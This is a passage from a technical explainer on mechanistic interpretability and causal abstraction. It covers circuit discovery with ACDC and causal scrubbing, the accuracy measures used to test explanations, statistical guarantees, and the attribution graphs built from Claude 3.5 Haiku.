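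The explanation also led to a prediction about new inputs. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the right name should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again made GPT-2 rate the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding one that mentioned John again had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

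The circuit also has clear gaps. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They also compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The two differed little when the heads were chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for the worst choices, they found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

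The 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 away from the full model's. A smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, came within 0.1. The less complete circuit therefore looks better if circuits are judged only by how well they do the task.

### Deleting edges automatically

Wang and colleagues chose each patching experiment by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works as follows:

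1. Choose the graph, a set of prompts that show the behaviour, a matching prompt without it for each of them, and a threshold t. Record every activation on the matching prompts.
2. Start at the output node, and take one of the edges that lead into it.
3. Replace the value that this edge carries with its value on the matching prompt. Edges deleted earlier keep their replacement values.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the full network's output. Delete the edge for good if the distance has grown by less than t, and restore it otherwise.
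5. Repeat this for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back, until no nodes are left.

The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(G‖H) = Σ p_G log(p_G / p_H),

where p_G and p_H are the probabilities that the full network G and the current circuit H give to each possible next token. It is zero when the two agree completely. ACDC deletes an edge e if

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < t.

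Each test compares the circuit with its state just before that test, so many small losses can add up. The order of the tests can also change the result.

ACDC's best-known success is on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. On the names task, one eight-minute run kept nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. That is about a third of the circuit, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the result as rediscovering the complete circuit.

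A lower threshold kept 443 of 32,923 edges and found two heads that work against the right answer, but it also added heads that are not in the published circuit. These extra heads are not necessarily mistakes, since Conmy and colleagues warn that the published circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and omit important ones. Their reconstruction of the names circuit, with 1,041 edges, had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the model on the same prompts.

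Matching a published circuit also doesn't guarantee that the new one works. Conmy and colleagues tested a four-layer model that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions:

| Circuit | Edges | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| Published circuit, as reconstructed | 37 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.58 |
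| ACDC, maximising the logit difference | 98 | 0.32 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the published one, and both prefer a wrong name on average. ACDC needed more edges to preserve the behaviour.

Redundancy causes a more basic problem. Suppose a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q), which is 1 if p or q is 1. Suppose also that both are 1 and ACDC tests p first. Replacing p with 0 leaves the output at 1, so ACDC deletes p. Replacing q with 0 then changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps q. The circuit has only one of the two inputs, and the order of the tests determines which.

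ACDC has also produced new hypotheses. Chris Mathwin and colleagues used it to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They found that much of the information about gender passes through the word "is", which is not obvious from the sentence. They then checked the attention patterns in ordinary runs, which agreed with the circuit.

### How much the substitute matters

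The choice between zeros, means and values from other inputs also matters outside our toy network. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of a network rely on the average value of earlier ones. Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who developed the causal scrubbing test described below, argue that means also take the network too far from activations it could have. Conmy and colleagues preferred values from another input, but repeated their experiments with zeros.

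The table shows how well ACDC and subnetwork probing identified the edges of known circuits. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. The last two tasks use small transformers that researchers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit is known for certain.

| Task | ACDC, other input | ACDC, zeros | Probing, other input | Probing, zeros |
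|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Later year | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Proportion of a symbol (compiled) | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

When ACDC replaces activations with zeros instead of values from another input, its result on the names task drops from good to close to chance, while its result on list reversal improves from very poor to perfect. No substitute is best for every task. Using a value from another input preserves whatever information the two inputs share. For example, a component that only encodes a word's position has the same value in both runs, so ACDC would delete it as unnecessary. To avoid this in the compiled transformers, Conmy and colleagues had to scramble the position information in the second input.

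A circuit that behaves well under one substitute may also do so by chance. On a task of continuing repeated text, using zeros as the substitute gave circuits closer to the full model. Conmy and colleagues then scrambled the model's weights, which left it unable to do the task and with no real circuit to find. But subnetwork probing with zeros could still find circuits that partly reproduced the original behaviour.

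Even published circuits that work may be larger than necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six of them. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the six had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### What newer methods have changed

ACDC tests edges one at a time, which is slow for a large model, so most of its successors use the gradient estimates of attribution patching instead. If a component has the value c on the original prompt and c′ on the matching one, the estimated effect of swapping it is

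(c − c′) · ∂F/∂c,

where F is the measure of performance. The estimate is good if F changes roughly in a straight line between the two values. It fails on the either-or example above. With p and q both at 1, a small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the method finds neither input. In practice such failures seem to matter less than one might expect, since a gradient method did best overall on the circuit track of the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

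Other work from 2025 changed the graph by splitting components by token position or by pruning parts of several sizes together. Splitting by position matters because a head can do different jobs at different places in a sentence. Attribution graphs use learned features as nodes, and these features are often easier to label than heads. The other methods still return a subgraph of the network's own parts, which somebody has to interpret.

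Researchers now also use AI agents to interpret networks, but the names task has become a poor test of these agents. An agent that can recall the published circuit doesn't need to run any experiments to find it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, including the name movers and the heads that suppress the repeated name. GPT-5 wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

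### Causal scrubbing

An ablation replaces only the parts that a circuit leaves out. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, also tests claims about the parts that remain. If a hypothesis implies that some neurons matter only because they record whether x₁ equals x₂, we should be able to replace their values with those from any other input that gives the same answer to that question. The test makes every such replacement at once:

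1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph, and specify which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables.
2. Take a base input and work backwards from the output. Give each part that the hypothesis leaves out its value from a random input.
3. For each part that the hypothesis includes, draw a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value as on the base input.
4. Apply the same procedure to the parts that feed into it, with new random draws, until reaching the network's inputs.
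5. Compare the network's average performance after all these replacements with its original performance.

For example, on the base input 0, 0, 1, 0 the first pair is equal and the second is not. Scrubbing could replace the values of the first two hidden neurons with their values on the input 1, 1, 0, 1, and the values of the other two with their values on 1, 0, 0, 1. If the hypothesis is right, the output will still be false.

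The usual score is the share of the loss recovered,

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model),

where L is the average loss, a measure of prediction error. L_random is the loss when the network's answers are matched with the wrong inputs at random. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did no harm on average. Since the score compares averages, replacements that help on some inputs can hide damage on others.

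Redwood Research applied the test to a tiny transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and each closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one. The researchers had already worked out by hand how parts of the network contribute to the decision. Their broad claims recovered 88% to 93% of the loss, while a more detailed version recovered 72%.

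The lower figure, 72%, is worse than it sounds, because the detailed version had a loss of 1.22 after scrubbing. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability would have had a loss of about 0.57. The score is still 72% because the network is extremely confident, which makes L_random very high when its answers are matched with the wrong inputs. The researchers reply that this confidence also increases the loss from the scrubbed network's remaining mistakes, and that recalibrating its probabilities would probably bring the loss well below 0.57. That seems plausible, but it means we can't read 72% as the share of the network's behaviour that the hypothesis explains.

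ACDC is a restricted form of causal scrubbing. At each step, it tests a hypothesis in which every edge either matters completely or doesn't matter at all. It never replaces the values on the edges it keeps, so it doesn't test which differences between those values matter. Full causal scrubbing does test this, but it can be much slower. If a component influences the output by several routes, each route gets its own copy of the component with its own random inputs, and the number of routes can grow exponentially.

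### When the tests disagree

Causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to choose replacements. It never intervenes on that model, so it doesn't check what the model predicts when a variable changes. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe it with the same three-variable model they use for circuits. Interchange interventions do change the high-level variables, but in practice researchers compare only the final outputs.

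A third test, for a locally consistent abstraction, checks one step at a time. It requires an explicit translation from the network's values to each high-level variable. We take the network's values for a variable's parents in an ordinary run and compute the variable in two ways. First we compute the next step in the network and translate the result. Then we translate the parents' values and compute the same step in the small model. The two results must be equal. The test doesn't follow the effects of a change beyond that step.

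We can compare the three tests on the thirteen-variable network with four hypotheses:

- **Equality gates.** This is the original circuit, in which each pair of first-layer neurons records whether two inputs are equal.
- **Unneeded neurons.** The second-layer neurons that hold a and b don't matter, and the output depends only on the two neurons that compare a with b.
- **Stored pairs.** Each pair of first-layer neurons stores the exact values of its two inputs, and the output rule does all the comparing.
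- **Stored input.** Each pair of first-layer neurons stores all four inputs, and the output uses the first pair's copy.

For the second hypothesis, we swap the neurons that compare a with b, and for the others, the pairs of first-layer neurons.

| Hypothesis | Interchange interventions passed | Correct outputs after scrubbing | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality gates | 100% | 100% | accepts |
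| Unneeded neurons | 94% | 88% | accepts |
| Stored pairs | 100% | 100% | rejects |
| Stored input | 50% | 100% | rejects |

The local test accepts the hypothesis of unneeded neurons because the two remaining neurons are enough to determine the output in every ordinary run. The other tests mix values from different runs. For example, if both pairs differ and we copy a 1 into the neuron that holds ReLU(a − b), the small model predicts false, but the network subtracts 1.98 and returns true.

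The stored-pairs hypothesis is wrong because the first two hidden neurons are 0 for both the input 0, 0 and the input 1, 1. No translation of their values can recover which of these inputs the network received, so the local test rejects the hypothesis. The other two tests accept it because the supposed extra information never affects the output. If we compare only outputs, a small model can pass even when it contains details that the network has already discarded.

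The stored-input hypothesis is further from the truth, yet it passes causal scrubbing perfectly. It implies that every difference between inputs matters, so scrubbing may replace an activation only with its value on the identical input, which leaves performance unchanged. Interchange interventions reveal the error. If the hypothesis were true, copying the first pair of neurons would always produce the source input's output, but it does so only half the time.

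Only the equality gates satisfy the full equation for causal abstraction, which also covers the intermediate variables. The full equation isn't always the right standard, because someone who only wants to predict the network's answers on ordinary inputs can ignore the neurons that hold a and b. But editing the network requires knowing about those neurons, since the effect of an edit to a neighbouring neuron can depend on their values.

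## How much may the smaller graph get wrong?

The equation for causal abstraction either holds or fails, but most explanations of trained networks are only partly right. The best small model of how Alpaca compares prices, for example, had an IIA of 0.90. Whether that is good enough depends on where the errors fall and what we want to use the smaller graph for.

### Approximate abstraction

Scientists often rely on models that are only roughly right. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful. Its main example is a model of El Niño, a climate pattern in the equatorial Pacific. The low-level variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid. The high-level model replaces them with two much simpler variables, and its predictions are informative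 but not exact.

An approximate abstraction allows the network's translated state to differ from the small model's state, and measures by how much. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the three choices this involves: a distance d between two high-level states, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S that turns all the distances into one number. In our earlier notation,

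error = S[d(τ(Solve(L_i)), Solve(H_ω(i)))], with i drawn from P.

IIA is the version in which P covers interchange interventions, d records only whether the outputs match, and S is the average.

Suppose the low-level model adds two whole numbers, and we propose a smaller model that rounds both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them. For 12 and 25, the true sum is 37, which rounds down to 30, and the smaller model also returns 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 and 25, the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the smaller model still returns 30 because it misses the carry from the last digits.

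There are 100 possible pairs of last digits, and 45 of them add up to 10 or more. If all pairs are equally likely, the small model is wrong by 10 in 45% of cases and right in the rest, so its average error is 4.5. This average depends heavily on P. It is zero if we test only numbers that end in 0 to 4, because no carry occurs, and 10 if we test only numbers that end in 5 to 9.

### The average and the worst case

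Beckers and colleagues use the largest distance instead of the average, which removes the need for a probability distribution. In our example, the worst error is 10. The two measures can disagree about which of two models is better. Suppose we change the small model so that it adds 5 to its answer:

| Small model | Exactly right | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round both numbers down and add | 55% | 4.5 | 10 |
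| The same, plus 5 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

The second model is always wrong, but never by more than 5. It is the better choice for ruling out large errors, unless getting the most accurate answer on a typical pair matters more, in which case the first model is better.

We also have to decide which interventions count towards the worst case. The circuit for the thirteen-variable network is correct for every interchange intervention, so its worst error on those is zero. But the circuit fails if we can set neurons to any value, as it did when we held the first hidden neuron at 1,000. A worst-case limit over every possible activation would probably rule out almost any small model of a trained network.

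The average error is easier to measure than the worst error, because we can estimate it from a random sample of interventions. A sample gives only a lower bound on the worst error, since an untested intervention could produce a larger one. If the smaller graph fails on a share p of interventions, n random tests all miss the failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it fails on one intervention in 1,000, we need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

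*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) checked this relationship on transformers compiled from a known program that ranks the numbers in a list by size. The proposed explanation was right except when the first number was the smallest, in which case it wrongly predicted the highest rank. In a list of ℓ different numbers, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. Detecting the error reliably took roughly 2.5ℓ tests. That number depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the transformer.

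### Size against accuracy

A larger graph can usually match the network more closely. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then shrank its 512-neuron second hidden layer. One method removed the neurons whose activations varied least. Another merged neurons into weighted sums. Each test swapped some values in the smaller layer between two images, made the matching swap in the full network, and compared the two networks' predicted digits.

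| Method | Neurons left | Agreement when half the values are swapped | Agreement when a tenth are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing neurons | 64 | 36% | 63% |
| Removing neurons | 128 | 49% | 92% |
| Removing neurons | 256 | 69% | 99% |
| Merging neurons | 64 | 46% | 93% |
| Merging neurons | 128 | 48% | 96% |
| Merging neurons | 256 | 56% | 98% |

Both methods do better with more neurons, but the choice of interventions matters at least as much. The same 256-neuron network agrees with the original 69% of the time under one test and 99% under the other. At 64 neurons, merging neurons does much better than removing them under the milder test, so graphs of the same size can differ greatly in accuracy. Even a graph with 64 neurons in one layer is too large for most people to follow.

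Accuracy alone can't tell us where to stop, since the full network and a bare table of correct answers are both perfectly accurate, but neither explains how the network works. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the strength of an explanation separately from its accuracy. They define strength as the number of inputs for which the explanation proposes some internal structure. A more detailed explanation can be wrong in more ways, so strength and accuracy tend to pull in opposite directions. (The complexity of the variable mapping is a further trade-off, since a flexible mapping can improve the score by itself.)

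They tested this on GPT-2 small, which they had trained further until it could perfectly add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. They used DAS to look for intermediate variables in each layer: the separate numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total.

They could find each separate number in layers 1 to 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, no model of the separate numbers or of a pair's sum was fully accurate. The most accurate pair was X + Y, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y.

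The causal model with the total as its only intermediate variable had perfect IIA in every layer, even the early ones where GPT-2 had not added anything yet. This causal model predicts that copying the variable will always produce the source input's answer. As with the two nouns in BERT, the subspace can match this prediction by holding the three numbers separately for later layers to add.

### Different explanations for different inputs

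The middle layers may score poorly because GPT-2 is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues address this by combining several small models into one that uses different intermediate variables depending on the input. The combined model can use none for some inputs, which leaves them unexplained.

For example, suppose a layer matches the X + Y model on 600 of the 1,000 ways to choose the three numbers, and the Y + Z model on another 250. A combined model could explain those 850 inputs and assign no internal structure to the other 150. For a stronger explanation, we could assign those 150 to whichever model fits them best, but we would lose some accuracy. In experiments on addition and a logic task, Pîslar and colleagues found that combined models explained more inputs than single ones at every level of accuracy.

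Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, start with a single explanation and look for the inputs on which it works. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly. This separates failures of the explanation from the network's own mistakes.
2. Use DAS or a similar method to find a place in the network that partly matches a high-level variable.
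3. Swap values between pairs of inputs, and connect two inputs if the swap has the predicted effect in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This checks that the division holds beyond the sample, and helps to describe it.

In their 2021 search, Geiger and colleagues required every swap in a group to work, so a few failures could break up an otherwise consistent group. Finding the exact largest group is also too slow for big graphs, so Li and colleagues start from the ten best-connected inputs and add others one at a time.

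They first tried the method on a version of GPT-2 small trained to decide whether "(Q₁ and Q₂) or Q₃" is true, where each Q is a simple fact about whether two tokens match. They used only one high-level variable, the final answer, and found a place in layer 7 where it had an IIA of about 0.78. At that place, the inputs split into two groups, one where "Q₁ and Q₂" was false and one where it was true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them.

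We would expect this if that place stores only Q₃. When "Q₁ and Q₂" is false, the answer is the same as Q₃, so copying Q₃ also copies the answer. When "Q₁ and Q₂" is true, the answer is true whatever Q₃ is, so copying Q₃ correctly leaves it unchanged. If each fact is true half the time, such a place would pass about 81% of random swaps, close to the observed score.

The split suggested that "Q₁ and Q₂" should be a separate variable. Li and colleagues added it, found a near-perfect match for it, and repeated the procedure on an earlier partial match to separate out Q₁. They concluded that the network follows the original formula and not "(Q₁ or Q₃) and (Q₂ or Q₃)", which always gives the same answer. However, they could describe the groups this neatly partly because they had built the three facts into the task.

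In the second test, Gemma-2-2B answered questions about a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". The proposed explanation was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the answer from it. Only 24% of pairs were connected at the tested location in layer 15, but the explanation worked well when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last. An earlier study had found the same pattern by checking each position by hand. On new inputs, a rule based on position picked out a group with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used SAE features raised this to 98%.

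The third test shows why a high score within a group can be misleading. Li and colleagues looked for a variable for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B and got an IIA of only 14.3%. They then used the method to find groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two cities that share it should change nothing, so neurons with no effect would also score high. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

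### How sure can we be of a measured score?

Even with a fixed set of interventions, a score from a limited sample can be too high or too low by chance. Asiaee starts with a standard result for scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality. To estimate an average to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, we need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random tests. For 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 tests, and a margin of one point takes 18,445.

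This calculation assumes that we choose the number of tests in advance. But researchers often watch the score and stop when it looks good, which gives them many chances to be misled by a lucky run. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give a range after every test, with a 95% chance that all of the ranges contain the true value. Researchers can then stop whenever they like, but the margin is wider. After 5,000 tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.9 points if the number of tests was fixed in advance, while the simplest confidence sequence gives 4.6.

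A second type of confidence sequence is often much narrower. It works like a gambler betting against a claim such as "the true score is 90%", at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the gambler's money grows twentyfold, we reject the claim at the 95% level. When scores vary little, we can reject false claims quickly. For the 256-neuron network with neurons removed, this method needed 64 tests to establish at least 90% agreement under the milder swaps, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

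The same tools help with other common problems:

- **Comparing two explanations.** Asiaee tests both on the same inputs and swaps and looks at the difference. At 256 neurons, merging neurons beat removing them at random by 3.3 points. The simple method's margin of 6.7 points leaves it unclear which is better, but the betting method's margin of 1.6 points settles it.
- **Searching for failures.** A researcher who finds one failure may want to test similar swaps more often. This makes the plain average too pessimistic, so Asiaee gives less weight to swaps that the researcher has made more common. In the high-scoring example above, searching this way doubled the number of tests needed to establish the score, from 64 to 131, but it was more useful for finding failures.
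- **Picking the best of many.** The highest score among 144 attention heads is likely to be partly luck. A simple correction is to divide the allowed chance of error, δ, by 144.

A narrow margin of error doesn't make the underlying test a good one. Asiaee also evaluated circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small by restoring a few heads to their normal values during a run on an altered prompt. Restoring three name-mover heads recovered 96.4% of the model's preference for the right name, and 110 tests were enough to establish a figure of at least 90%. Yet Wang and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowers that preference by only 5%, because backup heads take over. The restored values also include the results of earlier heads' computations, so the 96.4% is weak evidence of how the model chose the name. Asiaee says explicitly that these guarantees cover the estimate, not whether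 the explanation captures the right causal structure.

### Do the scores detect wrong explanations?

We can check a measure of accuracy by applying it to systems whose correct explanation we already know. Méloux and colleagues built ten such systems, including gas particles described by a gas law, animals described by predator-prey equations, and a simulated computer chip described by its instructions. They also made incorrect explanations for each system and compared more than thirty measures to see which distinguished correct explanations from incorrect ones.

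Measures based on interventions did best overall, but IIA detected only two of six errors the researchers designed to be hard to see. IIA compares only outputs, and it doesn't test the parts of the system that an explanation leaves out.

Méloux and colleagues propose an alternative called the causal abstraction error, which averages the distance between predicted and actual states over random interventions. The interventions can change several high-level variables at once, and some of them put random values into the leftover variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant. This measure detected all six errors, but it missed two of them without the tests on leftover variables. In most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

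These results are a good reason not to rely on IIA alone, although the new measure still needs testing on errors that its designers did not choose. Its tests on leftover variables can also be too strict, because a variable that an explanation can leave out may still affect the network's output. Our circuit for the thirteen-variable network leaves out the second hidden layer, but that layer still passes the results of the comparisons on to the output. Putting random values into it would often change the output, so the measure would penalize a correct circuit.

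### Guarantees beyond the tests we run

We can estimate the average error from a random sample of interventions, but sometimes we want a guarantee that covers every intervention of a certain kind. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get one. The method starts with a set of candidate explanations that all fit the observed data. It repeatedly chooses an intervention on which some candidates disagree, runs it, and discards the candidates that predicted the result incorrectly. It stops when the remaining candidates agree about every allowed intervention. If the correct explanation was in the original set, all the remaining candidates predict those interventions correctly.

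They tried this on images of three coloured handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two matters, and the task is to decide whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could get every answer right from colour alone. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks were wrong 26% of the time, just as they would be if they relied on colour.

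The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image for networks built with one internal unit per digit. All of its guarantees held to within the chosen tolerance whenever the correct explanation was among the candidates.

The guarantee can fail without warning if every candidate is wrong. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks in which the unit for the first digit had no effect on the output, although every candidate assumed that it did. The method chooses tests that separate the candidates, and testing this unit would not have done so because they all agreed about it. In the broadest tests that included interventions on the unit, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these. Some random tests are therefore worth running alongside the chosen ones.

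A mathematical proof can cover every input without assuming that one of the candidates is right. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues used mechanistic explanations of small transformers to prove guarantees about the transformers' performance. A correct explanation can make such a proof much shorter. Suppose a network has to compare two pairs of objects, and each object can be one of 100 kinds. Checking every input takes 100⁴ (100 million) runs. But if we can prove that the later layers receive only two results, whether the first pair matches and whether the second does, we need to check only 10,000 cases for each pair and the four combinations of results.

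In a trained network, the later layers usually receive other small variations. A proof has to allow for the worst effect these could have, even if they almost always cancel out. So an explanation can be very accurate on average and still give a weak guarantee.

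## Can the smaller graph be found without guessing it first?

Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search both require someone to propose a small model first. ACDC doesn't, but a person still has to interpret the circuit it finds. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) point out that we can propose steps for adding two-digit numbers because we know how to add. We have no such knowledge for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

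Trying every explanation is not practical either. There are 21,147 ways to sort the eight hidden neurons of the thirteen-variable network into separate groups, counting those that leave some neurons out. For the 16-neuron layer in which DAS found the two comparisons, there are about 83 billion. For each grouping, we would still need a way to translate the neurons' values into values of the high-level variables, and a rule for every high-level variable. These counts also exclude groupings in rotated coordinates, of which there are infinitely many.

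Some methods avoid guessing the graph by making a general assumption about how networks are built, such as that only a few parts matter for any one input. They search for parts that fit this assumption, and researchers interpret those parts afterwards.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features inside a language model led to one particular word on one particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. They tried it on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. It has six steps:

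1. Train a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the output of the model's MLPs from their inputs. Put it in place of the MLPs to get a replacement model.
2. Choose a prompt. Add a constant to each predicted MLP output to cancel the transcoder's error on that prompt, and hold the attention patterns at their original values.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
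4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a layer computes instead of rebuilding the layer's own activations. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

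a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l) and ŷ_l = D_{1→l} a_1 + … + D_{l→l} a_l.

Here x_l is the stream at layer l, a_l holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_l is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets small positive numbers to zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

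The 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy words don't inflate the figure. Even so, a model whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is a poor stand-in for it. The constants in step 2 are set to make the two models' outputs match on the chosen prompt, so that match is not evidence that the models work in the same way.

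Once the attention patterns are fixed, a feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier activations. The edge from a source feature to a later one has strength a × w, where a is the source's activation and w is the weight between them. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 give an edge of strength 1.

To prune the graph, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge's strength, then scale these values so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled strengths, then A + A² + A³ + … adds up the influence along paths of one step, two steps and so on. The researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. They can usually remove nine in ten nodes while losing about 20% of what the graph explains. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, one of 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one of 27 nodes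 scored 0.58.

### What the graphs show, and what they miss

The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its active features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but on this prompt only the word's first letter, D, matters. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merged the three into one node. They tried to automate the merging by clustering, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

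For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer. One path combines a 6 and a 9 into a number ending in 5. Others place the sum near 92, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. An interchange intervention is a stricter test, because the small model has to predict the new answer exactly.

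Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Changes to the local replacement model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects became less similar over more layers. The checks on individual graphs were fairly lenient, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, picked the range of layers where the change had the largest effect, and kept the attention patterns fixed.

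Fixing the attention patterns is the method's most serious weakness. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that information about "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". In another example, the model is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, in which the graph is almost useless.

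The transcoder can also misrepresent the original model's steps. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt about capitals on which single-layer transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merges the repeated Copenhagen features into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, but it hides the reinforcement. If the reinforcement does happen in the original model, the simpler graph has the wrong causal structure.

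According to a summary on the website Knowledge Atlas, the graphs gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. This figure is second-hand, but it fits the limits that Ameisen and colleagues describe. A method that works on a quarter of prompts can still be useful for exploring a model, but not for checking its behaviour on all prompts.

Anthropic has since released open-source tools for making the graphs and used them on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend the method. In 2026, a team led by Goodfire researchers built attribution graphs from parts of a model's weights, including its attention weights.

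### From one prompt to a general algorithm

An attribution graph describes one run of the network, while the small models in earlier sections were meant to cover every input. We could try to generalise by using the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. But a large weight between two features has no effect on any real input if the features are never active together, and with millions of features, such weights hide the useful ones. Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they looked only at features that were active on two-digit additions. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and they formed a general version of the graph for 36 + 59.

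*Neuron Dependency Graphs*, an earlier attempt from 2022, builds a general graph from the neurons themselves. It treats each neuron as either on or off and looks for approximate logical implications between neurons, such as "if this neuron is on, that one is on too". The implications found in the training data also held on the test data. The paper reports that the graph responded to interventions the same way the network did.

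In the thirteen-variable network, whenever the first hidden neuron is on, the second-layer neuron that holds a is on and the second hidden neuron is off. Only the first of these implications is causal, because turning on the first hidden neuron makes a positive but doesn't change the second hidden neuron. A pattern in ordinary runs can therefore suggest an arrow that isn't there, and only an intervention can rule it out. On/off values also lose information whenever the network uses the size of an activation.

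### Discovering variables from shared connections

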